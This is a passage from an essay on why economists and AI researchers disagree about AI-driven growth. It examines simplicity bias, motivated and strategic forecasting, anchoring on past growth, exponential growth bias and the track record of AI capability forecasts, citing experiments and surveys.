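A forecast that growth will stay at 2% is simpler still, since it has one number and no mechanism. It has an excellent record in the United States, but only for the modern period. If incomes had always grown by 2% a year, people 1,000 years ago would have been about 400 million times poorer than people today.

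Steady growth is also a knife-edge case. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the population is constant and the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, growth stays steady only if Φ is exactly 1. It dies out if Φ is lower and explodes if Φ is higher. Clancy's example of steady growth needs a similar coincidence, since growth would speed up if machines took over 2% of research tasks a year instead of 1%.

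The case for 2% therefore rests more on its record than on theory, and that record comes from an economy that still needed a lot of human work. Someone who expects 2% growth to continue after AI can do everything people do is also using a simple model outside its tested range. Clancy avoids this mistake because he thinks advanced AI would raise growth and only doubts that anyone can calculate by how much.

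### Whether growth forecasters prefer simple models

Nobody seems to have measured whether people who forecast growth give simple models too much credit. The closest evidence suggests that experts may prefer complex ones. In a 1978 survey that Green and Armstrong describe, the great majority of 21 leading econometricians thought that more complex methods would forecast better. In a 2012 experiment, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read two research abstracts and tended to rate an abstract more highly if it included an equation taken from an unrelated paper. An explosive growth model might therefore gain unearned trust from its equations rather than from its simplicity.

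Researchers could test whether economists favour a model for its simplicity or for its forecast by showing them two models that fit past growth equally well, one with a single mechanism and the other with several. The simpler model would predict explosive growth for half of the economists and steady growth for the other half. If both halves gave the simpler model more credence than its fit to the data justified, that would show a preference for simplicity. If both halves instead favoured whichever model predicted steady growth, or whichever predicted explosive growth, their prior views about future growth would be the better explanation.

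## Believing the forecast that suits one's interests or hopes

An economist may favour models that predict a boom because she has good reason to expect one, or because she wants one. If her wishes affect how she weighs the evidence, that is motivated reasoning. People accuse both AI enthusiasts and sceptics of this. The accusation is easy to make but hard to test, because almost everyone who forecasts AI's effects could gain or lose from them.

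### How a wish affects reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want a particular answer still try to be rational. They believe the answer only if they can build a case for it that would convince a neutral observer, but they build that case from a one-sided selection of what they know. For example, a student who hopes to do well at university may remember more of her past successes than her failures. She then logically concludes that she will do well, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite.

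Someone who hopes for an AI boom could think first of the Industrial Revolution, while someone who dreads one could think first of computers, which left US growth near 2%. Neither would feel biased, because both precedents are real.

People also apply stricter standards to unwelcome evidence. In an experiment Kunda describes, heavy caffeine consumers were less persuaded than light consumers by an article reporting that caffeine promoted a disease, and the pattern reversed when the article reported that caffeine protected against it. People who disliked the conclusion listed fewer strengths in the research and thought its methods less sound, but they still rated its strong parts above its weak parts.

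People can move their beliefs toward what they wish only as far as they can find a justification that seems reasonable to them. Growth forecasts make one easy to find. Acemoglu's estimate, for example, multiplies four inputs. Making each input a quarter larger raises the ten-year gain from 0.71% to 1.7%, and making each a quarter smaller lowers it to 0.22%. The high figure is nearly eight times the low one, yet a forecaster could probably defend every choice that led to either.

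Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people are more likely to distort a belief when being wrong would do them little harm. A professor who misjudges growth in 2050 may have retired by then and will probably lose nothing, whereas a firm loses money if it is wrong about next year's demand.

Bénabou and Tirole also review evidence that people respond more to good news than to bad. In one study, students estimated graduates' average earnings and their own future earnings, then learned the true averages. They raised their own expected earnings by $347 for each $1,000 by which they had underestimated the average, but lowered them by only $159 for each $1,000 by which they had overestimated it. The second figure is imprecise.

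A forecaster who responded more to good news than to bad would become biased upwards even if the evidence were balanced. Suppose she gets ten pieces of good news about AI and ten of bad, each suggesting growth one percentage point higher or lower than she had thought. If she raises her forecast by 0.35 points for each piece of good news and lowers it by 0.16 for each piece of bad, it ends up 1.9 points higher.

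Intelligence offers little protection against this bias. In experiments by Kahan and colleagues that Bénabou and Tirole describe, people who scored highest on numeracy and reflective thinking reasoned best about neutral questions, but were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome evidence on charged subjects such as gun control. By contrast, numerate people in Kuchler and Zafar's survey generalised less from their own experience. Economists and AI researchers may therefore be better protected against cognitive errors than against motivational ones.

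### Experiments that assign the stakes at random

In the 1970s, critics argued that such results might not be caused by wishes, because people who want different things often start with different beliefs. A heavy coffee drinker may doubt that caffeine is dangerous because she has drunk it for years and feels well. The same problem arises with AI workers, who differ from other people in both their information and their interests. Researchers can avoid it by randomly assigning which outcome each participant wants.

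In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit in pairs. One student in each pair played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000 after a road accident, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. They then guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a reward if they were close. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took.

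Students playing plaintiffs guessed that the judge's award was higher than students playing defendants did, by an average of $21,783. That gap was large given that the judge had awarded $30,560. The students had a reason to guess honestly, so they were probably not just bluffing. About 35% of the pairs failed to settle.

The bias seems to arise while people read the evidence. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Bénabou and Tirole describe, students who learned their role only after reading the file disagreed much less. Babcock and colleagues also asked half of their pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Among those pairs, the gap fell to $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and only 4% failed to settle. The students had evidently understood the other side's points but given them too little weight. In their review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*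 (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein likewise attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

Simply telling people about the bias did not help. They expected their opponent to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune. An economist who accuses AI companies of wishful thinking, or an AI researcher who accuses economists of it, may be making the same mistake.

Being assigned a side can quickly affect people's beliefs. Spamann (2024) randomly assigned law students to represent one side in a mock Supreme Court hearing. After 40 minutes or less with the case, over 50% of those representing the petitioner predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with fewer than 20% of those representing the respondent.

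An experiment by Mayraz, which Bénabou and Tirole also describe, is closer to economic forecasting. He randomly assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Their forecasts leaned towards the price that would benefit them, and how far they leaned depended on how much money was at stake.

These experiments are good evidence that a stake can change a sincere forecast. But we can't infer from them how much owning shares changes an AI researcher's forecast of growth, because she has held the shares for years and has far more evidence to consider than a student with a case file.

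### Money, hope, fear and loyalty

People can have a financial motive without owning shares. Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that people will find it harder to accept bad news about valuable things they can't easily sell, including specialised skills. An engineer who has spent ten years learning to train AI models and a translator whose skills AI might make worthless both have such a stake, but they would gain from opposite outcomes.

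Hope can bias people who have no money at stake, because looking forward to something is pleasant in itself. A patient who expects AI to cure her disease within ten years may feel better today than one who expects to wait forty. She could harm herself if her belief in a cure led her to stop her current treatment, but expecting high economic growth would rarely lead her to do anything harmful.

Fear often leads people to avoid the truth. Bénabou and Tirole note that many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test. Someone afraid of losing her job to AI might similarly prefer to believe that AI will achieve little. But pessimism can also be useful. Some athletes play down their past wins to make themselves train harder. A campaigner might convince himself that a danger is greater than it is in order to stay motivated.

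Loyalty to a group can spread a false belief. Suppose a company has bet everything on an AI boom that isn't coming. Each colleague who keeps spending makes the eventual failure worse, which makes the truth more painful and gives everyone else more reason to ignore it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, this is most likely when colleagues share a fate, have few ways out, and face a failure that is unlikely but disastrous. Laboratory staff who own shares in their employer share its fate, but those who could easily find another job have a way out.

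People can also become attached to a position because they have stated it. Kunda reviews experiments in which people freely agreed to argue for a view they did not hold, and afterwards moved towards it. She attributes this to their wish to avoid feeling foolish. The change disappeared when researchers gave people a tranquilliser, which suggests that discomfort had caused it. Forecasters who have publicly promised a boom, or publicly mocked the idea, would feel a similar discomfort if the evidence contradicted them.

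### Forecasts published for their effect

A forecaster who is merely seeking attention may not believe his own number, which makes him a strategic forecaster and not a motivated reasoner. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed how economists could publish different forecasts even if they all privately agreed. In their model, employers pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for publicity, which goes to those who turn out to be right. A forecaster who publishes x can expect to earn:

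constant − s × (x − μ)² + b × P × f(x) ÷ n(x)

μ is the average outcome that everyone privately expects, f(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x, and n(x) is the number of people who forecast x. P is the value of the publicity. The weights s and b are how much the employer cares about accuracy and publicity.

Suppose 100 forecasters agree that growth next year has a 50% chance of being 2%, a 25% chance of being 1% and a 25% chance of being 3%. They care only about publicity, which is worth $1 million, split equally among those who are right. If all 100 forecast 2%, each can expect $5,000. Someone who switches to 3% has only a 25% chance of being right but would win alone, so he can expect $250,000. Others will switch too, until 50 forecast 2%, 25 forecast 1% and 25 forecast 3%, at which point everyone can expect $10,000.

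Half of the forecasters have now published a number they think is probably wrong, but the average forecast is still 2%. So in this model, competition for publicity spreads the forecasts out without changing their average.

Laster and colleagues compared the model with 1,197 forecasts of US growth that 129 organisations gave to a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent forecasters to value publicity most, because they have to attract clients, and industrial corporations to value it least, because they use forecasts for their own planning. On average, the independent forecasters' predictions differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points and the corporations' by 0.37.

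The forecasts did not lean consistently up or down by industry. A forecaster's industry explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, but under 1% when the direction of the difference was also considered. Laster and colleagues call their evidence for strategic behaviour indirect. Forecasters far from the consensus may instead have been sincerely overconfident.

An earlier study by Ito, which Laster and colleagues cite, did find that exchange-rate forecasts tended to favour the forecaster's employer, though Ito could not tell whether this was deliberate. Such a bias is easy to detect because importers and exporters want exchange rates to move in opposite directions. Laster and colleagues could not make a similar comparison because their data did not show which firms gained most from strong growth. Researchers studying AI forecasts could try one, for instance by comparing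 forecasters at chip makers with those at publishers whose business AI threatens.

Long-range AI forecasts also differ from those in the model because forecasters get attention when they publish, decades before anyone can check the forecast. In the model, no one gains by predicting something impossible, but an economist who predicts 30% growth in 2045, or no growth, can get headlines whether or not the prediction is plausible.

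People may also come to believe forecasts they first made for strategic reasons. Bénabou and Tirole discuss the theory that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them persuade others. If law students came to favour their side within 40 minutes, a founder who pitches to investors for years may well come to believe his pitch. There may then be no clear answer to whether he is lying or deluded.

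### Whether people expect AI just in time for themselves

Critics often allege that AI researchers expect AI to arrive in time to save them from death. In 2007, the magazine editor Kevin Kelly formulated the Maes–Garreau law, the claim that people expect such technologies to arrive near the end of their own lives.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They used 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, 17% would fall in that ten-year window.

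The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner. If everyone lived to 80 and followed the law exactly, a 30-year-old would predict AI in 50 years and a 70-year-old in 10. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI in the same collection of predictions.

This is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but it doesn't rule out all wishful thinking about death. A 35-year-old who hopes AI will save her would be happy with any date in the next few decades. The test only detects predicted dates near the end of the forecaster's life, so it would miss a general tendency to expect AI too soon. It also concerns the arrival of AI, not economic growth.

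Armstrong and Sotala also considered a more strategic motive. Forecasters who put AI 15 to 25 years away can claim to be working on something important with little risk of being proved wrong during their careers. About a third of the expert predictions fell roughly in that range, which they called weak evidence of this motive. They thought it more damaging that non-experts gave almost the same dates. However, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that a spreadsheet error had caused this similarity, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

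### Which forecast each person would want

Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, academics and students at Boston University, accuse both sides of motivated reasoning. They cite predictions by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, including Amodei's claim that AI might eradicate most forms of disease within ten years. They suggest that people who would gain so much from a prediction have probably convinced themselves it is true, so these men are not necessarily lying.

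Kumar and colleagues make a similar charge against intellectuals and artists who criticise AI. AI threatens these people's incomes and may reduce the status they get from skills that used to be scarce. Many also dislike large technology companies, and condemning AI can win approval from their friends and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues quote the psychologist Paul Bloom, who compared asking academics about ChatGPT to asking taxi drivers about Uber.

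A critic of AI can have reasons to want either a low or a high growth forecast. A translator might take comfort in thinking that AI is useless, and so expect little growth. But if she wants the government to protect her job, she has a reason to believe that AI is powerful enough to replace her. A safety researcher and a salesman could both predict explosive growth, the researcher because it makes her warnings more urgent and the salesman because it attracts customers.

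The table gives plausible directions for several motives. They are inferences, not measurements.

| Person | What they might want | Effect on their growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory head speaking to investors | Money for the company | Higher |
| Laboratory head speaking to regulators | Fewer rules and lower taxes | Lower |
| Investor or employee with AI shares | A higher share price | Higher |
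| Person hoping for cures or abundance | A better future, soon | Higher and earlier |
| Safety researcher | Reassurance that disaster is unlikely | Lower |
| Safety researcher | Proof that the work matters | Higher |
| Translator | Reassurance about her job | Lower |
| Translator seeking legal protection | Proof that AI is a threat | Higher |
| Economist known for doubting booms | To have been right | Lower |
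| Opponent of the AI industry | Proof that its products are hype | Lower |
| Opponent of the AI industry | Proof that it has too much power | Higher |

Several people appear twice, so knowing someone's job or politics isn't enough to predict a bias. Anyone alleging bias can explain any forecast by picking whichever motive fits it, so they should name the motive, and say whether it would push the forecast up or down, before looking at the forecast.

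The two rows for laboratory heads also suggest a way to detect strategic forecasting. If the same person predicts 10% growth to investors and 3% to a parliamentary committee in the same month, he can't believe both. If he gives everyone the same number, he is more likely to be sincere, though he may still be biased.

### What researchers have tested

In a survey by Karger and colleagues, AI experts were somewhat more optimistic about growth than other groups. The investment column *How fast is AI going to develop?* attributes this partly to "talking your own book", a traders' phrase for praising investments you own. The column doesn't say whether the experts were exaggerating on purpose or had convinced themselves, and it doesn't test its explanation. Better information or a selection effect could also explain the gap, which was small for forecasts to 2030.

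Kumar and colleagues don't test their accusations either. They criticise arguments about AI's reliability, environmental harm and use of copyrighted work, so even if they are right about AI critics' motives, we learn little about sceptical growth forecasts.

Laster and colleagues tested year-ahead growth forecasts that had nothing to do with AI, and Armstrong and Sotala tested predictions about AI but not about growth. The bargaining experiments show that motivated reasoning is real, and people who forecast AI-driven growth are probably not completely free of it. But we can't tell from this evidence whether the average forecast is too high or too low.

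Researchers could adapt the experiment with farmers and bakers by promising half of a group of forecasters a bonus if AI companies' shares rose over the next year, and the other half a bonus if the shares fell. Everyone would then read the same evidence and forecast economic growth, with a separate reward for accuracy on short-term questions. If the groups' forecasts differed, the bonus would be the likely cause. The difference would probably understate the effect of a large shareholding, since a shareholder has much more at stake than a small, one-year bonus.

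### Warnings that seem to go against interest

People often give more weight to a statement that could harm the speaker's interests. A letter from laboratory staff in July 2026 and calls by laboratory heads that September to slow AI development may seem to be such statements, because a company that develops AI more slowly may lose sales.

When someone warns that AI is becoming so powerful that companies should slow down, the call to slow down may be against their interest, but a salesman would also say that AI is powerful. Some critics therefore call such warnings advertisements. An investor who hears that a product could transform civilisation may want to buy shares in the company that makes it, even if the speaker sounds worried.

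A company head may also risk little by asking the whole industry to slow down. The company loses nothing if nobody does, and if everyone does, the leading company may benefit because its rivals can't catch up. The request would be stronger evidence of sincerity if the company gave up revenue without waiting for the others, or if it came from a company that was behind.

The advertising theory has weaknesses too. A warning can frighten away customers and lead to strict regulation, so it is a risky way to sell a product. The theory also explains warnings from employees less well than warnings from company heads. An employee gains little from a rise in the share price, and she may lose her job for criticising her employer. If she gives up shares to speak, she is almost certainly sincere.

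If the employee is sincere, she is not forecasting strategically, but she may still be engaging in motivated reasoning. She may want to believe that her work is historically important, or she may share her colleagues' mistakes. A call to slow down also doesn't necessarily imply a forecast of high growth, since someone could fear that criminals will misuse AI while expecting the economy to grow by 3%.

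Better evidence about growth would come from people whose forecasts don't suit them, as when Erdil disowned the 30% figure from his own group's model. The head of an AI laboratory who told investors to expect only a small rise in growth would be going against his interest more clearly than one who warned them about AI's power. So would an economist known for doubting AI who forecast a boom.

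## Biases that hold forecasts close to past growth

Economists may mistakenly forecast low growth even if they have nothing to gain from it. Critics say sceptics keep their forecasts too close to the growth rates of recent decades, underestimate how fast growth compounds, and assume future AI will only be a better version of today's.

### Anchoring on recent growth

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate closer to a number already in mind than the evidence warrants. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

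Any influence from the number on the wheel was an error, but past growth is relevant to future growth, and an economist who starts from 2% is doing what good forecasters usually do. To show that she is anchored, a critic has to show that she adjusts her forecast too little in response to relevant new evidence.

Besiroglu, who has since co-founded the AI company Mechanize, tried to explain why economists are cautious in a talk at Stanford University in October 2025. According to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he said that many of them think the regular growth since the Second World War is the safest thing to extrapolate. He said they also prefer simple models based on what they can observe, so AI that doesn't exist yet seems too speculative to include. In his account, they tend to study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper and spreads,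 and to neglect what happens when machines can do something entirely new. Besiroglu disagrees with these economists, and he offered no test of his explanation.

Forecasters who anchor on past growth stay too close to it, so their forecasts are too high when growth slows and too low when it speeds up. Morikawa (2020), in *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*, checked ten-year forecasts that economists made in Japan in 2006 and 2007 and found that most were too high. This is some evidence against the view that economists habitually forecast too little growth. Anchoring could have caused the error, but the 2008 financial crisis fell within those ten years, so bad luck may explain part of it.

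New technology has not made professional forecasters more optimistic. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle* (Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, 2019) contrasts economists who expect machine learning and robotics to cause a surge in growth with those who expect ageing and weak investment to hold it back. It examines long-range forecasts for 38 economies from 1998 to 2018 and finds that they became more pessimistic. The World Economic Forum's *Why economists and scientists disagree on long-term growth* (2018) complained that most forecasters had disregarded advances such as DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Growth did not surge in the following years, so forecasters were right to disregard these advances in their short-range forecasts.

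### What growth economists expect

Besiroglu supported his argument with a survey in which leading growth economists expected growth of about 2% a year over the coming century. He said most of them were 90% confident that it would be between 1% and 4%. The survey that best fits his description is in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2021) by Rennert, Prest and colleagues, who needed very long forecasts to estimate the damage from climate change. The participants included Acemoglu, Jones, Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, but not Angus Deaton, whom Besiroglu also named.

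In interviews of about two hours each in 2019 or 2020, ten economists gave a median and a range for income per person in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of their medians implied slower growth than in the past hundred years. The combined forecast gave a 1% chance that growth up to 2300 would average less than −0.6% a year and a 1% chance that it would average more than 4.4%.

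*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) reports an earlier survey on world growth per person up to 2100. Its results fit Besiroglu's summary about as well, with a median of 2.1% a year and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the 90% range is about 0.3% to 3.9%.

The economists whom Rennert and colleagues interviewed were unusually good at judging their own uncertainty. Nine of them also answered 11 questions whose answers the researchers already knew, giving a range for each. Six of the nine passed a standard statistical test of whether the true answers fell inside their ranges as often as they should. In earlier studies of this kind, about three quarters of 530 experts failed it. The test is weaker evidence that the economists can judge their uncertainty about AI's effect on growth,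 because someone can do this well for ordinary economic statistics and still misjudge an economy unlike any before.

When Rennert and colleagues asked economists what could cause high growth, the most common answer was rapid technological progress. The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, so some of these economists may answer differently now.

The researchers also gave all the participants the same historical growth data. That made the answers easier to compare, but it could have anchored the participants. A simple experiment could test this by showing half of a group of economists US growth since 1900 and the other half world growth since 10,000 BC. If the economists already knew both records and the two halves still gave different forecasts, the difference would be due to anchoring.

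Averages over centuries can also hide a short growth explosion. Suppose growth is 20% a year for one decade and 2% in every other year. Average growth from 2020 to 2300 is only 2.6%, well within the economists' range. If that decade came before 2100, average growth to 2100 would be 4.1%, which they considered highly unlikely. So their answers imply that such an explosion is highly unlikely this century, but they are compatible with one later.

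The final projections are weaker evidence than the interviews. Rennert and colleagues combined the survey with a statistical model and trimmed the model's most extreme results, partly because no country in their data had sustained growth above 3% a year for a century. Trimming them makes sense for climate policy, but it would be circular to cite the trimmed projections as evidence that growth can't exceed its historical range.

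### Underestimating compound growth

People also tend to treat compounding growth as if it were linear, an error that Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) call exponential growth bias in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*. In the best-known experiment, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 over five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach about 22,000 by the tenth year. Ninety per cent of participants guessed less than half that.

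In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers describe a formula that fits such guesses. If a series grows as e^(bx), where b is the growth rate and x is the number of steps, people continue it as though the rate were βb, with β typically below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so someone with a β of 0.2 would multiply by about 1.2 at each step instead of 2.7, and would expect an index of about 400 in the tenth year.

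The error depends heavily on how fast the series grows and how researchers present it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, an experiment about an epidemic, participants estimated the number of cases after 30 days, starting from 974:

| What participants learned | Median guess | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases grow by 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Cases double every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 |
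| Cases grow by 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Cases double every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |

Participants given doubling times made much smaller errors, and when growth was slow, their median guess was slightly too high. A logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line, also helped people in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*. Participants in that study still underestimated growth in the middle of the Covid pandemic, so knowing about the problem was not enough to prevent the error.

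The bias of adding yearly growth instead of compounding it hardly matters at ordinary rates of economic growth. Over ten years at 2% a year, an economy grows to 1.22 times its original size, and adding gives 1.20. At 30% a year, it grows to about 14 times its original size, but adding gives only 4.

Underestimating compound growth could lead some forecasters to dismiss explosive growth and others to accept it too easily, depending on the question they are asked. A forecaster asked how large the economy will be in 2050 may give too small a number for the growth rate she has in mind. If she is asked for the growth rate instead, she may find 30% a year more plausible than she should, because she doesn't realise that it would make the economy about 700 times larger in 25 years.

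It is also unlikely to explain economists' forecasts. Rennert and colleagues gave participants who preferred to think in growth rates a spreadsheet that converted those rates into income levels, and most economists can do this calculation anyway.

The bias could matter more when people judge AI itself, because some of its inputs have grown exponentially. Even specialists can miscalculate exponential growth, and they sometimes overestimate it. In his 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu said that the computing power used to train AI had doubled every six months for a decade, growing roughly 100-million-fold. That rate gives twenty doublings in a decade, which is about a millionfold increase.

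### Judging future AI by present AI

A more serious charge against sceptics is that they estimate what AI will do from what it already does. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the better way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. But he expects most future economic gains to come from tasks that AI can't do at all or does very badly. Past trends are little help in predicting progress on those tasks, because a system may score close to zero on a test for years and then improve quickly.

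He gives several examples of people who based their expectations on the AI of their time and missed what came next. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would do well at tasks for which a programmer could write out rules. Machine learning then produced systems that could do many tasks without anyone writing the rules. Later, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, because that was what the systems of the 2010s were good at. Their description missed AI that writes text and makes images. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do, which did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

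Erdil thinks Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year makes the same mistake. It takes the share of tasks that AI could affect from a study of language models, and the share of those tasks that firms would automate at a profit, 23%, from a study of computer vision. Erdil considers the result reasonable for AI that is just "LLMs, but better" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), but he doesn't think AI will remain that limited for ten years.

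He instead asks what a task requires in principle. The human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so that is enough for any mental task people do. A person of 30 has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning to be an adult takes about 10^24 operations. The largest AI systems passed that figure around 2023. He argues that they lacked a learning method as good as the brain's.

Nobody knows how much computing it would take to find one, so Erdil spread his uncertainty evenly over each tenfold increase in computing. His range ran from what the world had already used (10^26 to 10^30 operations) to 10^45, an upper limit on what evolution could have performed. He expected total computing to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold steps and give a roughly 20% chance of finding one by then. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong,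 then argued that the chance should be significantly higher because engineers can compensate for a worse method with more computing.

The calculation shows that human-level AI by 2030 needn't require anything physically extraordinary, but the 10% estimate depends almost entirely on spreading the uncertainty evenly up to 10^45. If the upper limit were 10^35, the same method would give a chance of between a third and 60%. A forecaster who thinks that AI lacks something other than computing power could choose a much lower probability.

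Erdil's examples also show that basing forecasts on present AI can make them too high. Frey and Osborne's well-known study estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what would become technically possible, not how many jobs would disappear. Many readers nevertheless took the figure as a forecast of job losses, and losses on that scale have not happened.

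People who expect fast progress can be anchored too. Some participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament argued that teammates who cited the impressive recent pace of AI were giving too much weight to a few recent years (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

### How forecasts of AI's abilities turned out

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides some of the best evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in past tournaments. They debated in teams for four months and submitted their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

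One question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores. The institute's later panel of experts also underestimated how many of a set of hard programming problems AI would solve, forecasting 14% when AI went on to solve 33%.

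An event with a 2.3% chance sometimes happens, so the Olympiad result alone doesn't prove a bias. But it favours the AI experts, who considered it almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. One would expect this if AI experts knew more about future models, although their forecast was also low. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to events unlike those in the past.

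Other forecasts predicted advances much too early. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research led to modern AI, said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million self-driving taxis on the road the next year, but in 2020 Tesla had none.

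These failures are well known because they are embarrassing, so they can't show how often forecasts of fast progress are wrong. The tournament is fairer evidence because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. Still, the forecasts that were too low were about exam-style problems with answers that a computer or an examiner can check. Most of the forecasts that were too high were about whole jobs in the real world, and growth depends more on progress in those jobs than on progress in exam-style problems.

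### From better AI to faster growth

A forecaster can badly underestimate AI's test scores and still be roughly right about growth. If Acemoglu underestimated the share of tasks AI could do by the same factor as the panel underestimated its programming performance (33 ÷ 14, or about 2.4), correcting that input alone would raise his estimate from 0.07 to 0.17 percentage points a year. That is still in the lower half of the published range.

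Better AI would probably also change how many tasks firms automate and how much they save on each. If AI could do 40% of tasks, firms automated 60% of those, and each cost half as much as before, the gain would be 12% over ten years (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.1 points a year. Whether an error about capability matters therefore depends on how much capability affects adoption and savings, which are hard to infer from a test score.

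Forecasters can think highly of AI and still predict low growth. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to assume rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many mental and physical tasks, the experts still forecast US growth of only about 4% a year. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy pointed out that the enormous increase in computing power for AI had not accelerated economic growth by 2023.

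The tournament also included a question about growth, though nobody can score it yet. Participants estimated the chance that, in some year before 2100, world GDP would exceed 115% of its previous peak. The median was 2.75% among superforecasters and 19% among experts. These small probabilities are not very reliable. In a survey after the tournament, 23 AI specialists gave this event a median chance of 5% by 2100, but gave it a 15% chance by 2070 when the question called it "transformative AI". An event can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, so the name seems to have changed their answers.

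### When a century of steady growth stops being a guide

Sceptics can reply that a forecast of 2% growth rests on evidence rather than anchoring. Electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, but Clancy says they are hard to spot on a chart of US growth. Enthusiasts for each could have predicted a boom, yet a forecaster who ignored them and predicted 2% would have been about right every time.

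Forecasters call such a record a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. It deserves a lot of weight, but it contains less evidence than a hundred yearly figures suggest. The relevant cases are major new technologies, and Clancy names three. An old formula called the rule of succession gives a rough idea of what three failures are worth. If something has happened in s of n cases, it puts the chance for the next case at:

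(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

With no explosions in three cases, the formula gives a 1 in 5 chance of one in the next case. With none in ten, the chance is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The formula treats every possible frequency as equally likely before any cases are observed, so these figures are only illustrations, but they are close to Clancy's odds of 10% to 20%. The base rate supports doubt about an explosion, but not near-certainty that one won't happen.

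A base rate stops applying when a condition that held in all the earlier cases changes. A commuter whose train has taken 40 minutes every day for ten years should expect it to take 40 minutes tomorrow, even if a faster line is planned. Once that line opens, her past journeys are little help in predicting how long the new one will take.

Clancy argues that dockside cranes, factory robots and computers also took over human work, and the workers they replaced moved to other tasks without growth speeding up. In every earlier case, however, people still had to do many tasks. Besiroglu and Clancy agree that full automation, or much faster automation, would break the pattern. Past growth is therefore a good guide to the effects of AI that takes over tasks gradually, but a poor guide to the effects of AI that takes over everything.

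This difference should be visible before a growth explosion. Jones and Tonetti's rough estimates for US private business imply that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year between 1950 and 2023. Besiroglu expected computing power to go from enough to automate 20% of tasks to enough to automate 90% within a few decades at most. If that took thirty years and automation kept pace with computing power, machines would take over about 7% of the remaining tasks each year. The sceptics' base rate would still apply if the pace of automation were 2% a year, but at 7%, a sceptic who kept forecasting 2% economic growth on the precedent of electricity and computers would be anchored to past growth.

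Sceptics should therefore state in advance what would change their minds, as should people who say that higher output is only delayed. Brynjolfsson and Gordon have come close with a $400 bet, which Brynjolfsson wins if US productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average in the 2020s. Productivity rose by 2.7% in 2024, compared with an average of 1% to 1.5% since the early 2000s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). If Brynjolfsson wins, Gordon will have been too pessimistic, but 1.8% is so far below explosive growth that neither result would be strong evidence about whether an explosion is coming. A sceptic of explosive growth could instead name a threshold such as 4% productivity growth for five years in a row, which would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom.

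## What surveys reveal about the sources of disagreement

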